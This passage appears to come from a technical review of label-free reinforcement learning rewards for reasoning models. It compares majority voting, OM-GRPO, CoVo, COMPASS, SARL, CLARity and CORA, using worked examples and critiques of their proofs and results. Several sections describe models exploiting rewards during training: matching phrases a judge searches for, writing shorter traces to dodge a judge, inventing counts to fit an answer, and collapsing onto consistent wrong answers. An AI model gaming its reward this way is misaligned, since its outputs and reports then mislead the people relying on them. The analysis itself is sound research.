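Wilson and colleagues measured ρ on a four-billion-parameter model, using questions where the vote was usually right. It was about 0.022 for gradients from labels and 0.0004 or less for the errors, about the same as for a random reward. For 256 vectors, the formula gives a sum of about 41s when ρ is 0.022 and 17s when it is 0.0004. The first sum is larger because its vectors share a slight common direction, whereas unrelated vectors mostly cancel. As the batch grows, the errors become small compared with the useful signal, no matter how many of the votes are wrong.

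Across five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the expected update from votes pointed in the same direction as the expected update from labels, within the margin of error. In a further test with corrupted labels, flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the direction of the update intact, with an estimated cosine of 1.01, where 1 means the same direction. Flipping the same share by a rule based on response length reduced the cosine to 0.29. When the rule flipped about 31% of the rewards, the update turned away from the correct direction.

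A wrong vote has little effect even on its own question, because training on a question accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on it. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the update from votes in the first training batch would increase the chance of a correct answer on 82% of the 76 questions whose majority answer was wrong. They also ran the training and followed 66 hard test problems whose majority answer was wrong at the start. After 20 steps, the majority was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

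These results come from only one model and training runs of about 20 steps, and labels still worked better than voting. Majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% when the reward came from voting, and to 84.5% when it came from labels. Over nine consecutive steps, the errors also accumulated slightly faster than they would have if they were unrelated.

### Where the two accounts disagree

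Most of the findings by Wilson and colleagues are compatible with those by He and colleagues, although Wilson and colleagues present their account as a correction. The theorem describes one question whose majority answer never changes. Wilson and colleagues show that majority answers change when a model trains on many questions at once. Similarly, He and colleagues found that training on problems with wrong answers led their model to solve other problems.

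The accounts also cover different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues predict that voting will fail when errors share a direction. A model that answers "1" to every question makes this kind of error. Plausibly, errors are scattered at first and cancel out, then line up as one answer starts to win votes on unrelated questions. The 20-step runs are too short to show when that change begins.

Their practical advice does conflict. Wilson et al. recommend fresh and varied questions because errors may accumulate when a model keeps training on the same ones. He et al. found that repeating the same 32 questions for 600 steps was safe, while training on thousands of varied questions led to collapse. Neither team measured whether errors coincide in long runs on both small and large question sets, which would settle the matter.

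### Blocking updates to the answer tokens

Ye and colleagues propose OM-GRPO to address the shortcut through the answer tokens. It still computes rewards from the sampled answers, but leaves the final answer's tokens out of the update. The model can then raise its reward only by changing its reasoning or formatting.

This does not correct a wrong vote. On the pencil question, the final "12" would get no direct reinforcement, but "4 × 3 = 12" in the trace would still get an advantage of +0.77. OM-GRPO also replaces the all-or-nothing reward with each answer's share of the group, 5/8 for 12 and 3/8 for 15, but with only two answers, GRPO's rescaling turns these shares back into the same advantages.

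A second component can change the result by adding answers to the pool. The model reads pairs of its own traces and gives a short answer after each pair. Eight responses make 56 ordered pairs, so the pool grows to 64 answers. When a correct answer was available, the model chose it about 90% of the time. Suppose it chose correctly at that rate on the pencil question whenever the two traces disagreed, and repeated their shared answer whenever they agreed. The pool would then contain 36 votes for 15 and 28 for 12, and the correct responses would get the positive advantage. However, the 90% is an average, and the rate is probably lower on questions that most responses get wrong.

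Blocking updates to the answer tokens prevented collapse in these experiments. When Ye and colleagues restored the updates, collapse returned. Training was stable when the answer tokens received a quarter of the normal update, but half led to a gradual decline and three quarters led to rapid collapse. On the 14-billion-parameter model, OM-GRPO finished at 80.3%, compared with 75.1% for voting. Ye and colleagues also tried scoring the reasoning with a separate reward model instead, but all three reward models they tried led to collapse within about 40 steps.

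An evaluator also judged whether each trace supported its answer on AIME 2025 problems, and scored OM-GRPO at 80% and voting at 50%. It gave OM-GRPO's reasoning 89% for correctness, although the model solved only 2.5% of these problems, so the evaluator's judgements may be too generous.

### Training the model to check its own majority

Pan and colleagues train one model to both solve problems and check solutions. In their method, CoVerRL, the model writes 32 responses to each question, and a program finds the majority answer. The model then checks up to eight of the responses that gave this answer. If it accepts more than half of them, the question stays in training. Otherwise, the program drops it.

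The vote also provides the training signal for the checker. The model earns a reward for calling majority solutions correct and for calling a solution with the rarest answer incorrect. When it finds a fault, it writes a revised solution and earns a reward if the new answer matches the majority answer.

On the pencil question, the checker would ideally detect the missing free pack and reject 12. The program would then drop the question, which would keep the model from learning the wrong answer but wouldn't teach it the right one. If the checker accepted 12, the model would learn to answer 12 and to mark the correct solution wrong. The method therefore depends on the majority being right often enough for the checker to learn general signs of bad reasoning.

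The vote's accuracy on the remaining questions rose from 75% to 88%, and more than 90% of the rewards stayed correct. By the end, the checker filtered out nearly half of the wrong answers, up from about 22%, while discarding about 5% of the correct ones. Across four benchmarks, CoVerRL beat TTRL by 4.7 to 5.9 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Part of that gain comes from letting the model check and revise its answer during the test. On first attempts alone, the advantage was 2.7 to 3.8 points.

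Training a model to check its own solutions can fail if the accepted and rejected examples are not balanced. Pan and colleagues combined voting with an earlier self-checking method that did not balance them, and the checker learned to reject everything, which brought accuracy down to almost zero.

### Testing the vote with code and proofs

An outside check can supply information that the model's own votes lack. Liao and colleagues use a second language model to translate each trace into a short Python program. A response gets extra weight in the vote if its program produces the same answer. On AIME 2024, this raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter maths model from 15.8% with TTRL to 20.8%. Averaged over three benchmarks, the gains were between 1.5 and 2.9 points.

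This check is close to a test of answer-path consistency because it compares the result of the written steps with the final answer. It would catch a trace that multiplies four by three and then answers 15. But a faithful translation of "4 × 3 = 12" would return 12, so a response that left out the free pack could pass unless the second model detected the mistake while writing the code.

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter check. A system translates the question and the most common answer into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. If the system finds a valid proof, responses with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

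When there is no proof, a fallback reward gives the majority answer a small penalty and ranks the other responses by how common their answers are within that group. On the pencil question, a sound system would find no proof that the answer is 12, so the five majority responses would get about −0.0023 each and the three correct ones about +0.0039. GRPO would then rescale these rewards to advantages of −0.77 and +1.29, the same as the label would give.

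The same arithmetic does harm when the majority is right but the system fails to prove it. In a test on the training set, the system accepted 88.0% of correct answers, so the fallback would penalise the other 12%. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were correct. Lean rejects invalid proofs, but the translation can misstate the question, and a valid proof of the wrong statement still earns the reward. A language model acting as judge accepted 96.1% of correct answers, but only 75.9% of the answers it accepted were correct.

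How the model is rewarded when no proof is available matters almost as much as the proofs. When Chen and colleagues rewarded the majority answer in those cases, a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 34.2% across nine benchmarks, below the 41.4% it reached with plain voting. Giving no reward in those cases produced 43.2%, and the full method 43.9%.

*JURY-RL* and *Don't Peek at the Answer* use the same three models and nine benchmarks, which cover maths, programming, following instructions and general knowledge. Their average scores are directly comparable:

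| Model | Before training | Voting | OM-GRPO | JURY-RL | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0% | 32.6% | 35.2% | 35.4% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0% | 30.9% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 41.4% | 43.3% | 43.9% | 43.9% |

Both repairs come close to training with labels on average, but not on every benchmark. On AIME 2024, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 18.3% with labels, 14.2% with OM-GRPO and 13.8% with JURY-RL. The table also makes voting look better than it would be in practice, because Ye and colleagues took each collapsing method's score from the point in training where it did best on a validation set with known answers. A developer without labels would not know when to stop.

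## Scoring whether each step of the reasoning leads to the answer

A voting reward ignores everything before the final answer. CoVo, which Zhang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, also scores the reasoning trace. At several points in the trace, a program checks which sampled answer the model gives the highest probability. The reward is high when this is the trace's own answer at most of the points. CoVo applies the probability rule for answer-path consistency throughout the trace, not just at the end.

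### Measuring the distance from each step to each answer

The program first splits a trace into T steps, for example at line breaks. State 0 is the question alone, state 1 is the question plus the first step, and so on up to state T − 1. The last state leaves out the trace's final step, which often states the answer.

The distance from a state s to an answer y is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens:

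d(s, y) = −(1/|y|) × Σⱼ log π(yⱼ | s, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and π is the model's probability for each token. If 15 is a single token, its distance is 0.36 at a probability of 0.7 and 1.61 at a probability of 0.2. The program calculates the distance from every state to every different answer in the group. This takes fairly little compute because the model only reads text. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, a seven-billion-parameter model read about 3,500 tokens a second but wrote 87.

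The name CoVo comes from two numbers that the program derives from these distances:

- Consistency is the share of states that are closer to the trace's own answer than to any other sampled answer.
- Volatility is the number of the last state that is closer to some other answer, divided by T.

Suppose two traces reach the same answer, and each has four states:

| | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Consistency | Volatility |
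|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | Other answer | Own answer | Own answer | Own answer | 0.75 | 0 |
| Trace B | Other answer | Own answer | Other answer | Own answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Trace A has a volatility of 0 because the last state closer to another answer is state 0. Trace B is again closer to another answer at state 2, so its volatility is 2/4.

Zhang and colleagues chose these measures because they differ sharply between correct and incorrect responses. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, average consistency was 0.82 for correct responses and 0.24 for incorrect ones. On MATH-500, average volatility was 0.27 for correct responses and 0.82 for incorrect ones. Part of the difference may reflect how common each answer is, because a model usually gives its most common answer a high probability from the start, and that answer is right more often than the others. The averages do not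 show whether the measures still distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones when the most common answer is wrong, which is when voting fails.

### One reward for each answer

CoVo groups traces by their final answer and gives every trace in a group the same reward. The simpler version of this reward, which Zhang and colleagues call linear, is the group's average consistency minus its average volatility. For traces A and B, it is (0.75 + 0)/2, or 0.375.

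In the main version, each trace becomes an arrow. Its length is the trace's consistency c, and its angle in radians is the trace's volatility v. The program adds up the arrows and divides the length of the result by the number of traces, G:

r = (1/G) × √((Σ c·cos v)² + (Σ c·sin v)²)

Trace A is the arrow (0.75, 0) and trace B is (0.439, 0.240). Their sum is (1.189, 0.240), which has a length of 1.213, so the vector reward is about 0.61.

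Zhang and colleagues prefer the vector reward because one unusual trace can distort the linear reward. They prove that increasing one trace's consistency never raises the vector reward by more than it raises the linear one. They also try to prove that the vector reward, like the linear one, falls when volatility rises, but that proof has a gap.

### Volatility nearly drops out

If only one trace gives a particular answer, the vector reward is the length of a single arrow, which does not depend on the arrow's angle. The reward then equals the trace's consistency, and volatility has no effect. If trace B were the only trace with its answer, it would get a vector reward of 0.5 but a linear reward of 0.

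The same thing happens in a larger group when every trace has the same volatility, because turning all the arrows by the same angle does not change the length of their sum. The vector reward penalises differences in volatility within a group, but not volatility itself.

The proof in the paper's appendix assumes that a rise in a trace's volatility moves it away from the rest of its group, in which case the vector reward does fall. But the reward can rise if the trace moves closer to the group. Suppose trace A's one lapse came at state 2 instead of state 0. Its consistency would still be 0.75, but its volatility would rise from 0 to 0.5, the same as trace B's. The two traces' arrows would then point in the same direction, and the vector reward would rise from 0.606 to 0.625. The linear reward would fall from 0.375 to 0.125.

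Volatility also has little influence when the assumption holds. It is always below 1, so every arrow's angle is within half a radian of the midpoint between 0 and 1 radian. Since the cosine of 0.5 is about 0.88, the vector reward, which is CoVo's main reward, is at most about 12% below the group's average consistency.

This does not seem to have hurt accuracy in maths. Without CoVo's other component, an exploration bonus, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.0% on MATH-500 when trained with the vector reward and 66.4% with the linear reward. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 51.6% and 50.8%. Zhang and colleagues did not test average consistency alone as the reward, so their experiments cannot show whether volatility contributes anything.

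### The pencil question, scored by CoVo

CoVo can favour a minority answer because its main reward depends on the average quality of a group's traces, not their number. But it can also favour a wrong answer. Suppose each response to the pencil question has four states, and the model gives 12 the highest probability before it starts to reason. The five traces that leave out the free pack might stay closest to 12 throughout, which gives them a consistency of 1. Among the three responses that answer 15, the sound trace and the lucky guess might be closest to 15 only at the last two states, which gives each a consistency of 0.5. The trace that calculates 12 and then answers 15 might never be closest to 15, which gives it a consistency of 0.

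The reward for answering 12 is then 1, and the reward for answering 15 is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 0.33. Because there are only two answers, GRPO's rescaling again produces the same advantages as voting, +0.77 for 12 and −1.29 for 15. If the traces ending in 15 had the higher average, the advantages would match those from the correct label.

The answer 12 wins partly because of state 0, which contains no reasoning and so favours whichever answer the model prefers from the question alone. With four states, state 0 accounts for a quarter of the maximum consistency.

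Grouping also weakens the check on individual responses. The contradictory response lowers the average for every response that answered 15, but it gets the same reward as the one with sound reasoning.

CoVo's formulas do not rule out the collapse that voting can cause, although Zhang and colleagues present CoVo as a defence against it. If all the responses to a question agree, every trace has a consistency of 1, because there is no other answer to be closer to. Zhang and colleagues exclude such questions. If one response differed, a collapsed model would presumably still give its usual answer the highest probability at every state, and that answer would get the higher reward. In their experiments, CoVo's rewards agreed with the correct labels more steadily than voting rewards did, but the training made only one pass through the data.

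### A bonus for unlikely steps

Because the main reward is the same for every trace in a group, only the second part of CoVo can separate them. This curiosity bonus is meant to keep the model exploring different solutions. For each new step, it is the average negative log-probability of the step's tokens, minus a penalty:

bonus = −average log-probability − ln(KL(P ‖ U) + 1)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's token probabilities, P, and a uniform distribution, U. The first part rewards steps that the model was unlikely to write. Zhang and colleagues added the penalty to keep a few extremely unlikely tokens from dominating the bonus. Reimplementations should use this formula, because the paper's pseudocode omits the first minus sign and would reward likely steps.

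Training with the bonus alone lowered the Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.6% to 61.8%, and the Llama model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 30.8% to 19.6%. Adding the bonus to the vector reward raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 0.2 points and lowered Llama's by 0.4. After training with the full method, the Qwen model's solutions were more varied than after GRPO with labels, but on most measures less varied than before training.

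### Small gains in the original experiments

Zhang and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on maths questions without using the labels. They used Reinforce++, an algorithm related to GRPO, and sampled 16 responses per question. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.0% | 63.6% | 76.4% |
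| No training, worked examples in the prompt | 48.2% | 65.4% | 77.2% |
| GRPO with labels | 51.8% | 67.4% | 78.2% |
| Reinforce++ with labels | 51.6% | 67.6% | 78.2% |
| TTRL | 51.0% | 67.8% | 78.2% |
| CoVo | 51.2% | 68.2% | 78.4% |

On the three-billion-parameter Qwen model, CoVo scores 0.8 points higher than GRPO with labels, or four questions out of 500, and two questions higher than TTRL. A score near 68% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

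CoVo scored higher than TTRL in 18 of 21 comparisons across three models and seven benchmarks, and tied in one. However, the 21 comparisons come from only three pairs of trained models. The lead was below one point on every benchmark except a set of 40 competition problems, where a single problem is worth 2.5 points.

The experiments also left little room for methods to differ. Even training with correct labels raised the smaller Qwen model's accuracy by only about 4 points, because its developers had already trained it to follow instructions and solve problems. Separately, the training questions came from a collection that draws on MATH, the source of MATH-500, so the model may have recalled some answers instead of working them out.

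### A larger gap when others repeated the comparison

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, compared CoVo with other methods on four different models. They trained each model for one pass through a set of maths questions, then averaged its accuracy over eight benchmarks in maths, science, general knowledge and programming:

| Model | Before training | CoVo | TTRL | Correct labels |
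|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 11.9% | 14.5% | 18.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 17.2% | 22.9% | 27.0% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 27.7% | 30.1% | 34.5% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.8% | 19.4% | 23.5% | 27.4% |

CoVo improved every model but scored about 4 points below TTRL each time. On MATH-500, training with labels raised the four-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 50.5% to 81.3%. TTRL raised it to 74.6%, achieving about three quarters of that gain, and CoVo raised it to 60.0%, achieving less than a third.

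This comparison is more informative than the original one because the methods had room to differ. But Wang, Liu and colleagues used GRPO instead of the original experiments' Reinforce++, which may have put CoVo at a disadvantage. They also used a labelled validation set to pick the best point in each training run, which protects voting's score from a late collapse. They were testing their own method, but neither CoVo nor TTRL is theirs, so they had little reason to favour one over the other. Their results make it hard to maintain that CoVo generally matches training with labels.

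Wang, Liu and colleagues also identify the other sampled responses as a source of noise in label-free rewards. They held one response fixed and drew 100 new sets of 15 other responses. With voting and three related methods, the fixed response's advantage often changed sign between sets. They did not run this test on CoVo, but its consistency score also depends on the other samples. For example, a state that is closest to 15 when the only other answer is 12 might be closest to 20 if another response gives 20.

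### Early agreement and faithfulness

Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy, the variety of the model's reasoning, and how often the reward agreed with the label. They argue that CoVo puts more emphasis on the quality of the reasoning than an outcome reward does, but they did not measure faithfulness or cut or edit the traces to see whether the answers depended on them.

The formulas suggest that CoVo could reward unfaithful traces. In the earlier example, two identical traces multiply five packs by three. In the faithful one, the model starts to favour 15 only halfway through. If 12 is ahead until then, two of the four states are closest to 15, so consistency is 0.5. In the unfaithful one, written after the model had settled on 15, that answer is ahead from the beginning, so consistency is 1. Causal importance (CIR) instead gives the faithful trace the higher score. CoVo gives its highest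 score when the model already favours the answer before it reasons, as it also does when recalling a memorised answer.

CoVo can also penalise a response for correcting its own mistake. In one response that Zhang and colleagues print, the model has to find the fourth corner of a parallelogram, given that its x-coordinate is greater than 7, and add the corner's coordinates. It first finds (6, −1), but 6 is too small, so it tries again and correctly finds (8, 9), which gives 17. If other responses had stopped at the first point and answered 5, the early states of this response might have been closest to 5, and its consistency would have been lower than that of a response that went straight to 17.

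The paper's theory does not show whether CoVo favours correct answers. One proof gives an upper bound on how long training takes to raise true accuracy by a given amount, but it assumes that the reward ranks the best answer highest and seldom favours wrong ones. Experiments would have to show that these assumptions hold.

### COMPASS: steadier votes and decisive tokens

Other methods score the reasoning without checking whether it leads to the answer. *Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes COMPASS, which adjusts the vote and adds a separate reward for the reasoning. Like TTRL, it trains on the test questions.

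Both parts use the margin at each token, which is the probability of the most likely token minus that of the second most likely. To adjust the vote, the program gives each response a weight called its confidence:

confidence = exp(−standard deviation of the margins)

This measures how steady the margins are, so a response in which the model was equally unsure at every token would get the maximum weight of 1. Margins lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is at most 0.5 and every weight is at least about 0.61. The adjustment can therefore change only close votes. On the pencil question, 12 would still win by 3.03 to 3 if its five responses had the lowest possible weight and the three for 15 had the highest.

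Xing and colleagues give an example from the 2024 AIME in which the correct answer, 204, and a wrong answer, 36, each received three votes. The weights added up to about 2.46 for 204 and 2.41 for 36, which broke the tie correctly.

COMPASS then multiplies the reward for the winning answer by a credibility score. The score is the highest confidence among the responses that gave the winning answer, divided by the highest confidence in the whole group. In the AIME example, the most confident response was wrong, and the score was 0.824/0.840, or 0.98. The score matters only because it changes the balance between the answer reward and the path reward. If the answer reward were the only reward, GRPO's rescaling would cancel the score, because it applies equally to every response that gets a reward.

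The path reward is a weighted average of the margins of the tokens in a trace. Each token's weight is proportional to e^h, where h is the entropy of the model's token probabilities at that point, so tokens where the model had several plausible options count for more. Suppose a trace has two tokens. The model is certain of the first, which has a margin of 1 and an entropy of 0. The second is an even choice between two options, with a margin of 0 and an entropy of 0.69. Their weights are 1/3 and 2/3, so the path reward is 0.33, compared with 0.5 for a plain average.

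A trace in which the model was certain of every token would get the maximum path reward of 1, even if the trace contradicted the answer. This makes the path reward similar to the certainty rewards that eventually degraded models in experiments by He and colleagues. The path reward can still detect incoherent writing. Of two responses with the same correct answer, one with a clear derivation scored 0.849 and one full of meaningless phrases scored 0.093.

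With Qwen2.5-7B, COMPASS scored 23.5% on AIME 2024 and 76.9% on MATH-500, compared with 20.0% and 76.6% for TTRL. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so the difference there is about one question. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, COMPASS scored 3.5% on AIME 2024, while TTRL scored 6.7%. Xing and colleagues suggest that a weak model is often uncertain because it is confused, and that rewarding decisiveness reinforces the confusion. They did not compare COMPASS with training on correct labels. When they removed COMPASS's components one at a time, the weighted vote accounted for the largest share of the improvement, which suggests that scoring the path contributed less.

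### SARL: rewarding the shape of the reasoning

*SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards the way a trace moves between different kinds of step, and never uses the final answer. A separate model converts each step into a vector representing its meaning, and a program groups similar steps into clusters, which might correspond to planning, calculating or checking. The program then draws a map with one point for each cluster and a line between two points whenever the trace moves directly between them.

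The reward combines two properties of this map:

reward = C/2 + 1/(1 + L)

C is the clustering coefficient, which measures how often two neighbours of a point are connected to each other. L is the average number of lines on the shortest route between two points. Wang, Li and colleagues chose these properties because earlier studies had linked them to accurate reasoning.

Suppose a trace consists of a planning step, a calculation and a check, in that order. Its map is a chain of three points, with C = 0 and L = 4/3, so its reward is 0.43. If the trace returns to planning after the check, the map becomes a triangle, with C = 1 and L = 1, and the reward rises to the maximum of 1. The extra step could be useful, or it could be an empty sentence that only resembles planning. The pencil response, in which the calculation gives 12 but the final answer is 15, would get the same reward if the final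 answer were 12.

Even so, training with this reward improved accuracy. Wang, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 933 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and tested it on four maths benchmarks. Its average accuracy rose from 64.5% to 72.2% with SARL, 71.7% with correct labels and 71.1% with TTRL. Each result comes from a single training run, so the differences between methods may be due to chance.

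The model may have learned something simple from all of these rewards, since they were so different but gave nearly the same result. Each method made the model's responses shorter. Responses were cut off at 8,192 tokens during training, and the untrained model averaged 7,728 tokens on AIME 2025 problems, so some of the improvement may come from learning to finish within the limit. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which writes no separate reasoning section, SARL raised average accuracy from 18.7% to 20.7%, while training with labels raised it to 23.3%.

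SARL's main advantage is that it doesn't need short answers that a program can compare. Wang, Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on open-ended requests such as writing and planning tasks. On WildBench, a collection of real user requests, SARL training with GRPO raised the model's score from 29.9 to 39.0 when GPT-4o was the judge. The gain was 5.3 points with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge and 1.8 with Claude Sonnet 5.

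To test whether a model could exploit the reward, Wang, Li and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each AIME 2025 problem and picked the one with the highest structure reward. For the untrained model, this response was correct on 50% of the problems, which were all the problems that any response solved. For the trained model, it was correct on 60%, although at least one response was correct on 80%. Increasing the number of responses from 32 to 256 raised the trained model's highest reward from 0.71 to 0.82 but hardly changed accuracy. After training, the reward still helped to identify good responses, but less reliably. Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that these checks cannot establish whether a trace is faithful.

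## Checking agreement from outside: judges, rules and resampled answers

CoVo measures agreement at many points in the trace, using the model's own probabilities. Other methods check whether the trace and the answer agree after the model has finished its response. A second model can judge whether they match, or a fixed rule can calculate the answer from quantities stated in the trace. A program can also keep the trace, have the model answer again, and check whether the answer changes.

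None of these checks needs a label, but all seven systems described here also reward the model for matching the label. Their results therefore mostly show what rewarding agreement adds when labels are available, not whether it can replace labels. Only one experiment, on images of tissue, also tried rewarding agreement without labels. Most of the systems train on multiple-choice questions, often about images or videos, and lucky guesses are common in that format.

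### Why designers worry about consistent wrong answers

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to compare two responses to a question and choose the better one. With an outcome reward, the model sometimes argued that response 2 was better and then chose response 1. They therefore added a judge, another model of the same size, to check whether the reasoning supported the choice. The full reward is:

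reward = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

The result score is 1 if the choice matches the label, the consistency score is 1 if the judge finds that the trace and answer agree, and the format score is 1 if the response has the required layout. Otherwise each score is 0. The table compares this formula with a plain sum, result + 0.5 × consistency + 0.5 × format, for responses with the right layout:

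| Response | R1-Reward's formula | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and consistent | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Correct but inconsistent | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong but consistent | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Wrong and inconsistent | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The formulas differ only when the answer is wrong but consistent. Zhang, Lu and colleagues feared that a plain sum would make the model care too much about consistency. A wrong answer earns less than a correct one in both columns of the table, so the danger is easiest to see when every answer in a group is wrong. Suppose GRPO samples eight wrong responses to a hard question, and six of them are consistent. Under R1-Reward's formula, all eight earn 0.5, so the model learns nothing from the question. Under the plain sum, the six consistent responses get an advantage of +0.58 and the other two get −1.73. The update then makes consistent wrong answers more likely, and the group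 contains no correct response to reinforce.

On the pencil question, where some answers are correct, R1-Reward's formula reduces the reward for contradiction but does not remove it. The response that calculates 12 and then answers 15 would get an advantage of +0.76, while the response with sound reasoning would get +1.51. The lucky guess would also get +1.51, because its faulty addition does lead to 15. The five consistent responses that answer 12 would get −0.76.

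Multiplying by the result score also removes the agreement bonus when there is no label. Of the seven systems, only R1-Reward and GRPO-CARE withhold the bonus from every wrong answer. The other five score a consistent wrong answer higher than an inconsistent one in at least some cases.

It is unclear how much the consistency term helped R1-Reward. Zhang, Lu and colleagues report that removing it caused so much hallucination that they could not get stable test results, but they give no figures.

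### Calculating the answer from stated counts

A judge can misread a trace. A fixed rule avoids this problem when the answer follows from quantities that the model has to state. *See, Measure, and Reason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used such a rule to train a model called ASPECT on questions about cells in microscope images. One example is which region has the highest density of lymphocytes, a type of immune cell. The model lists its cell counts in a fixed format before it answers. A program then applies the question's decision rule to those counts and compares the result with the model's answer. If the model lists 12 lymphocytes in one region and 7 in another of the same size, but its answer is the second region, the response fails.

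A correct answer earns 1 and agreement earns 0.5, whether or not the answer is correct. Responses that the program cannot read lose 0.1. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also trained versions of the model with only one of the two rewards, and tested them all on 759 questions:

| Reward | Accuracy | Agreement | Accurate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 70% | 94% | 44% |
| Label only | 72% | 92% | 43% |
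| Agreement only | 69% | 98% | 41% |
| Label and agreement | 75% | 99% | 47% |

A count is accurate here if it is within 10% of the annotated number, or within one cell for small numbers.

The agreement-only reward needs no labels, and it improved agreement without improving accuracy. The test is limited because the model had already learned from annotated counts and answers, and its agreement was too high to rise much. Still, the result is to be expected, because a model can raise this reward by changing either its answer or its reported counts. The rule doesn't prevent a model from choosing an answer first and then inventing counts to fit it.

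Adding a reward for agreement to the label reward gave higher accuracy than the label reward alone, but a score near 70% on 759 questions has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a 3-point difference could be due to chance. The final model also made many counting errors that the rule could not detect. For example, reporting 12 and 7 cells leads to the same conclusion as the correct counts of 20 and 9. Among the model's correct answers with complete counts, 49% of the required counts were outside the tolerance.

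Few questions have a decision rule that a program can apply, and a rule can use only the quantities that the model writes out. On the pencil question, a program could multiply the number of packs by the number of pencils in each. If the model wrote that there were four packs of three and answered 12, the response would pass.

### Judges that read the trace

Judges can check ordinary prose. In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used one to train a seven-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions from law and medical exams. In a pilot study on the legal questions, training with an outcome reward had raised the share of responses with logical fallacies from 7% to 31%.

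The judge is a general-purpose model that reads the trace and lists the options it endorses. It only has to recognise statements such as "option B is invalid", so it needs no knowledge of law or medicine. A response loses 1 point if the judge finds no clear verdict in the trace, or if the judge's list differs from the final answer. A final answer that matches the label earns 1 point. The penalty does not depend on the label, so a wrong answer scores 0 if it is consistent with the trace and −1 if it is not.

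Averaged over the two subjects, agreement was 75.3% with an outcome reward and 91.8% with CLARity. The paper's headline accuracy gain of 7.5 points counts only answers that are both correct and consistent, which rose from 51.4% to 58.9%. Ordinary accuracy rose only from 61.1% to 61.3%. CLARity also recombines easy questions into harder ones during training. Without this step its accuracy was 59.3%, so the consistency reward improved agreement without making more answers correct.

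The results for the 2,114 legal questions show what kind of agreement the model learned:

| Response | Outcome reward | CLARity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and consistent | 951 | 1,150 |
| Correct but inconsistent | 285 | 42 |
| Wrong but consistent | 513 | 840 |
| Wrong and inconsistent | 365 | 82 |

Consistent wrong answers increased more than consistent correct ones, so 42% of consistent responses were wrong after training with CLARity, compared with 35% after training with an outcome reward. This made consistency a less reliable sign of correctness.

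The judge's ability also affected how the model wrote. Using a much larger model's verdicts as the reference, Lin and colleagues found that a judge with seven billion parameters caught 94% of inconsistencies, one with 1.5 billion caught 40%, and one with 0.5 billion caught 21%. When they trained with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the model produced simpler and more superficial reasoning. Replacing the judge with a program that searched for fixed phrases lowered accuracy by 11.4% and led to short responses written to match the phrases.

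Even with the larger judge, CLARity needed a short initial training stage that rewards the model for discussing the options one at a time, so that the judge can find a verdict on each. Without this stage, the model learned to write much shorter traces that often left out discussion of individual options. Pres and colleagues warned about this kind of evasion.

Running a judge on every response also slows training. In CLARity, it increased training time from about 8 hours to more than a day. *CORA* instead uses a much smaller classifier based on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text implies another. The classifier receives the question and the trace, followed by a statement such as "The final answer is: 15", and estimates the probability that the statement follows from them. It learned from about 90,000 examples that GPT-5 had labelled as consistent or inconsistent. On new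 examples, it agreed with GPT-5 97% of the time for visual puzzles but only 81% of the time for maths.

CORA calculates one advantage from the label and format rewards and another from the classifier's score, and then adds them:

A = α × A(label and format) + β × A(consistency)

For maths and puzzles, α is 1 and β is 0.5. When every answer in a group is wrong but correctly formatted, the first part is zero, but the second still favours the more consistent wrong answers.

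With a seven-billion-parameter model, CORA improved accuracy on all five benchmarks compared with training on labels and format alone. Accuracy rose by 4 points on MathVision, a set of competition maths problems with images, and by 0.5 to 1.4 points on the others. With a two-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MathVision fell from 15.4% to 11.7%, and inconsistency rose. The paper suggests that small models often write traces with too little content for a consistency reward to improve.

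As with CLARity, much of the consistency CORA added was in wrong answers. On MathVision, consistent correct responses from the larger model rose from 9% to 15% of the total, while consistent wrong responses rose from 30% to 54%. Most of the change came from wrong answers that had previously been inconsistent. The share of consistent responses that were correct stayed about the same, at 23% without CORA and 22% with it. These figures imply far more inconsistency than the 15.8% and 8.3% in the paper's main results for the same models, perhaps because the two analyses treat responses with no clear conclusion differently.

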